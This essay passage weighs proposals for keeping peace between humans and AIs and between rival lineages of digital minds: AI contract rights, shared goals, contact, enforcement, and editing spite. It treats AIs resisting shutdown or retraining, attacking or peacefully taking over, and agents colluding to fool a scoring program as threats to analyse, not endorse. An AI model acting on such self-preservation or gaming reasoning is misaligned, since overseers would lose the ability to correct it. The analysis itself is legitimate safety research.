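The best-developed legal proposal for preventing war between humans and AIs is to let AIs trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company has a strong reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has a strong reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat each side as one player that can either attack or leave the other alone:

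| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would not solve this problem. It would make AIs better off only by making humans worse off, and humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger. A peace treaty would also fail, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't go to court to enforce it.

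Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Courts can enforce small deals. Suppose a product is worth 1 unit to its seller and 6 to a buyer, who pays 3 for it. Both gain, but without courts the buyer might take the product and refuse to pay, so the seller won't deliver it. With courts, both do better by keeping their word. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Billions of such deals could eventually make peace more valuable than conquest. AIs that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines.

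With the payoffs above, trade would have to add more than 2,000 units to each side's 3,000 to make peace better than attacking a peaceful partner. Even then, if the gains came only while both sides kept the peace, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack first, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade can therefore give both sides a reason for peace, but they still have to trust each other.

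Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs may still hire humans for less valuable work even once AIs do everything better. They are replying to the common objection that humans will then have nothing to sell. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 100 units of research or 50 of gardening, while a human can do 1 unit of research or 10 of gardening. The AI gives up 2 units of research for each unit of gardening it does, so both gain if, for example, it gives the human 1 unit of research for each unit of gardening instead. But this doesn't guarantee the human a living wage. If the AI could earn more by using the human's land for a data center than by trading with him, it might be better off taking the land.

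Trade could also make AIs so powerful that they no longer need to trade. In Goldstein's account of war, a rival that fears falling behind may attack a rapidly rising power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs might use their earnings to gain power, but argue that where the rights have any effect, they should on balance reduce the danger. They limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, because AIs that could easily defeat humanity might have no need to bargain. Humans could also lose control peacefully and legally if minds that can copy themselves gradually bought most of the economy.

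The proposal becomes more complicated if AIs form factions. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as one player partly on the grounds that copies with the same goals that can coordinate act like a single decision-maker. That might be true of the Johns, but a profitable contract with them wouldn't restrain the Marys. Hostility also makes trade less attractive. If a deal earns each side 3 units, a side with an *s* of 0.5 values it at 1.5, and a side with an *s* of 1 sees no benefit. Trade is therefore likely to work best between factions that do not yet hate each other.

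Human history offers encouraging but not decisive evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein point out that economically connected countries fight less often, but friendly countries may also choose to trade more. The great powers of Europe traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

Developers could do some of this without new laws. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying AIs' unintended preferences when this costs little, as long as the AIs aren't caught behaving dangerously. Refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. This approach would do little for a faction that wanted its rival's servers, because servers are expensive.

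### Shared goals

After the cabin raids in his Robbers Cave experiment, Sherif first tried bringing the two groups of boys together for meals and entertainment, but they insulted each other and threw food. His staff then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, a film cost more than either group wanted to pay, and a truck would not start until boys from both groups pulled it with a rope. Over several days, the hostility faded. Before these tasks, fewer than a tenth of the boys' chosen friends came from the other group. Afterward, the share was about a quarter in one group and more than a third in the other.

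This was a single camp, run by adults who wanted the plan to succeed. The boys had no long history of conflict and were about to go home. The result is good evidence that shared goals can end a new rivalry, but weak evidence about old ones.

A shared goal, such as a reliable power grid or protection from malicious software, would bring rival lineages of digital minds together only if they needed each other's help to reach it. If one lineage could learn everything another knew and then make more copies of itself, it would have less reason to cooperate. Employers could preserve that need by giving each lineage different skills or information, but then one lineage could disrupt the whole system by refusing to work.

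Shared goals can also unite digital minds against the people in charge, as they did when OpenAI's agents worked together to fool a scoring program. Anderson warns that training agents to avoid conflict may make them more likely to collude, and that training them to resist bad influences may make them more likely to fight. Any shared goal therefore has to include humans as well as both lineages.

### Contact between groups

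The meals at Robbers Cave failed, but contact between groups usually does some good. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. It is also unclear from many of these studies whether contact had made people tolerant or tolerant people had sought out contact.

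In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues therefore reviewed only experiments that randomly assigned people to contact and measured its effects later, and found just 27. Contact still typically reduced prejudice, but much less when the prejudice was racial or ethnic, and no study had tested racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25. Conflict between long-established lineages might resemble these neglected cases more than it does a disagreement between students.

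Contact could reduce bias only in digital minds that remember it. A John who was reset every evening would always meet the Marys as strangers. The agents that learned color preferences from scratch are some evidence that good experiences can overcome such a bias. Copying could make contact far more effective than it is in humans. If one John came to trust the Marys after a year of working with them, his employer could use him as the starting point for the next thousand Johns. But distrust would be copied just as well, so if one Mary betrayed him, a thousand new Johns could distrust every Mary.

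### Memberships that cut across groups

Rivals may also hesitate to fight if they share other memberships. In a memory test, people paid less attention to race when basketball teams were racially mixed. In Mali, traditional alliances connect families with certain surnames, often across ethnic groups. In a 2010 experiment there by Thad Dunning and Lauren Harrison, voters judged a politician from another ethnic group whose surname made him an ally about as favorably as a non-allied politician from their own group. The experiment didn't test whether such alliances would hold during a war.

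Companies could create similar ties by putting Johns and Marys on the same teams and rewarding each team as a whole. The teams would have to last long enough for their members to depend on each other, since a temporary copy that works for an hour has little time to become loyal to its colleagues.

Goldstein suggests giving AIs a strong national identity so that they side with human states instead of uniting against humanity. This would reduce the division between AIs and humans but could worsen the one between countries. If every American digital mind belonged to the John lineage and every Chinese one to the Mary lineage, they would be divided the same way by lineage, owner and nation, and a dispute over any of these could spread to the others. It would be safer for each country to employ several lineages and for each lineage to work in several countries. Governments might reject this because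 members of a lineage working for rival states would be well placed to spy.

### Common enforcement

An authority that could enforce agreements would address the commitment problem. If it could make the Johns give the Marys 45 units next month, the Marys would have no reason to attack today. Fearon observes that in a well-ordered state, the government's power to punish makes organized violence very dangerous to attempt. No comparable power restrains states in their dealings with each other. Common enforcement has worked within many states, but governments have also been cruel or taken one group's side.

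To restrain digital minds, such an authority would need to be able to cut off their computing power or freeze their accounts, and to prove which lineage had broken an agreement. Otherwise, a John could pretend to be a Mary and start a war between her lineage and another. Because language-model agents tend to copy the sharing norms they see, the authority could also publicize fair dealing and reprimand cheats in public. This might take less effort than punishment, but the agents copied bad norms almost as readily as good ones.

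Enforcement would not require hatred. Macé and colleagues want AIs to punish uncooperative behavior when it is useful, but admit that such punishment can be hard to distinguish from spite. A test might compare how an agent punishes insiders and outsiders for the same offense, as the Papua New Guinea experiment did with humans.

The hardest question is who would control the enforcers. The Marys wouldn't trust a court staffed by Johns, and both groups might try to take control of an authority that could switch off their servers. Inspectors drawn from several lineages, including humans, would reduce this danger as long as the inspectors didn't all fail in the same way.

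### Editing the drive, and who might abuse it

If Byrnes is right that a separate drive makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, designers could leave that drive out of digital minds. In the bargaining example, reducing *s* from 0.5 to 0 on both sides would triple the range of possible deals, from 6.7 units to 20. The two sides could still fight over a bluff or a broken promise.

Macé and colleagues suggest ways to reduce spite during training. Developers could judge agents by their own results instead of by whether they beat others, remove vengeful behavior from the human examples they learn from, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalize it. The benefit could last, because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. Macé and colleagues are not confident that these methods would work on an AI that had already developed goals its developers did not intend.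 They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

One risk is that a less hostile AI gets worse deals. Suppose both sides have an *s* of 0.5 and only the Marys remove their hostility. The least the Marys will accept falls from 46.7 units to 40, and the Johns may take advantage of this. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is. They would know, however, if they could read each other's code. Factions would then have a reason to remove their hostility at the same time, and each could check that the other had done so.

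Designers could also make minds more averse to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AIs so cautious about resources that a huge prize is hardly more attractive than a modest payment. Such an AI would choose whichever it was more likely to get. If it thought it had a 90 percent chance of being paid for cooperating and a 60 percent chance of winning a rebellion, it would cooperate. This would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. Fearon's model implies that risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so the same change might help keep peace between lineages.

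All these methods would give great power to whoever did the editing. A government could use them to make soldiers hate a particular lineage, or keep hating it after the war ended. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that most fanatical ideologies demonize outsiders and call for excessive punishment, and that future technology could help fanatics act on those wishes. A human recruit may lose his hatred after meeting the enemy, but a fanatical owner could edit a digital recruit so that no experience would change its mind.

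Removing hostility can also be abusive. A company could take away its workers' anger at being cheated and call it a safety measure. A state could make a conquered lineage too gentle to defend itself. Byrnes thinks a mind without spite could still stand up to bullies, but an owner who wanted obedience might remove that ability too.

Factions could agree to record every edit to a mind's social drives and let humans and minds from other lineages inspect the edits. The agreement would have to cover secret copies and backups, since a state could show inspectors its peaceful soldiers and keep a hostile version in storage. If one side refused to let the inspectors in, the others would need some way to make it comply without going to war.
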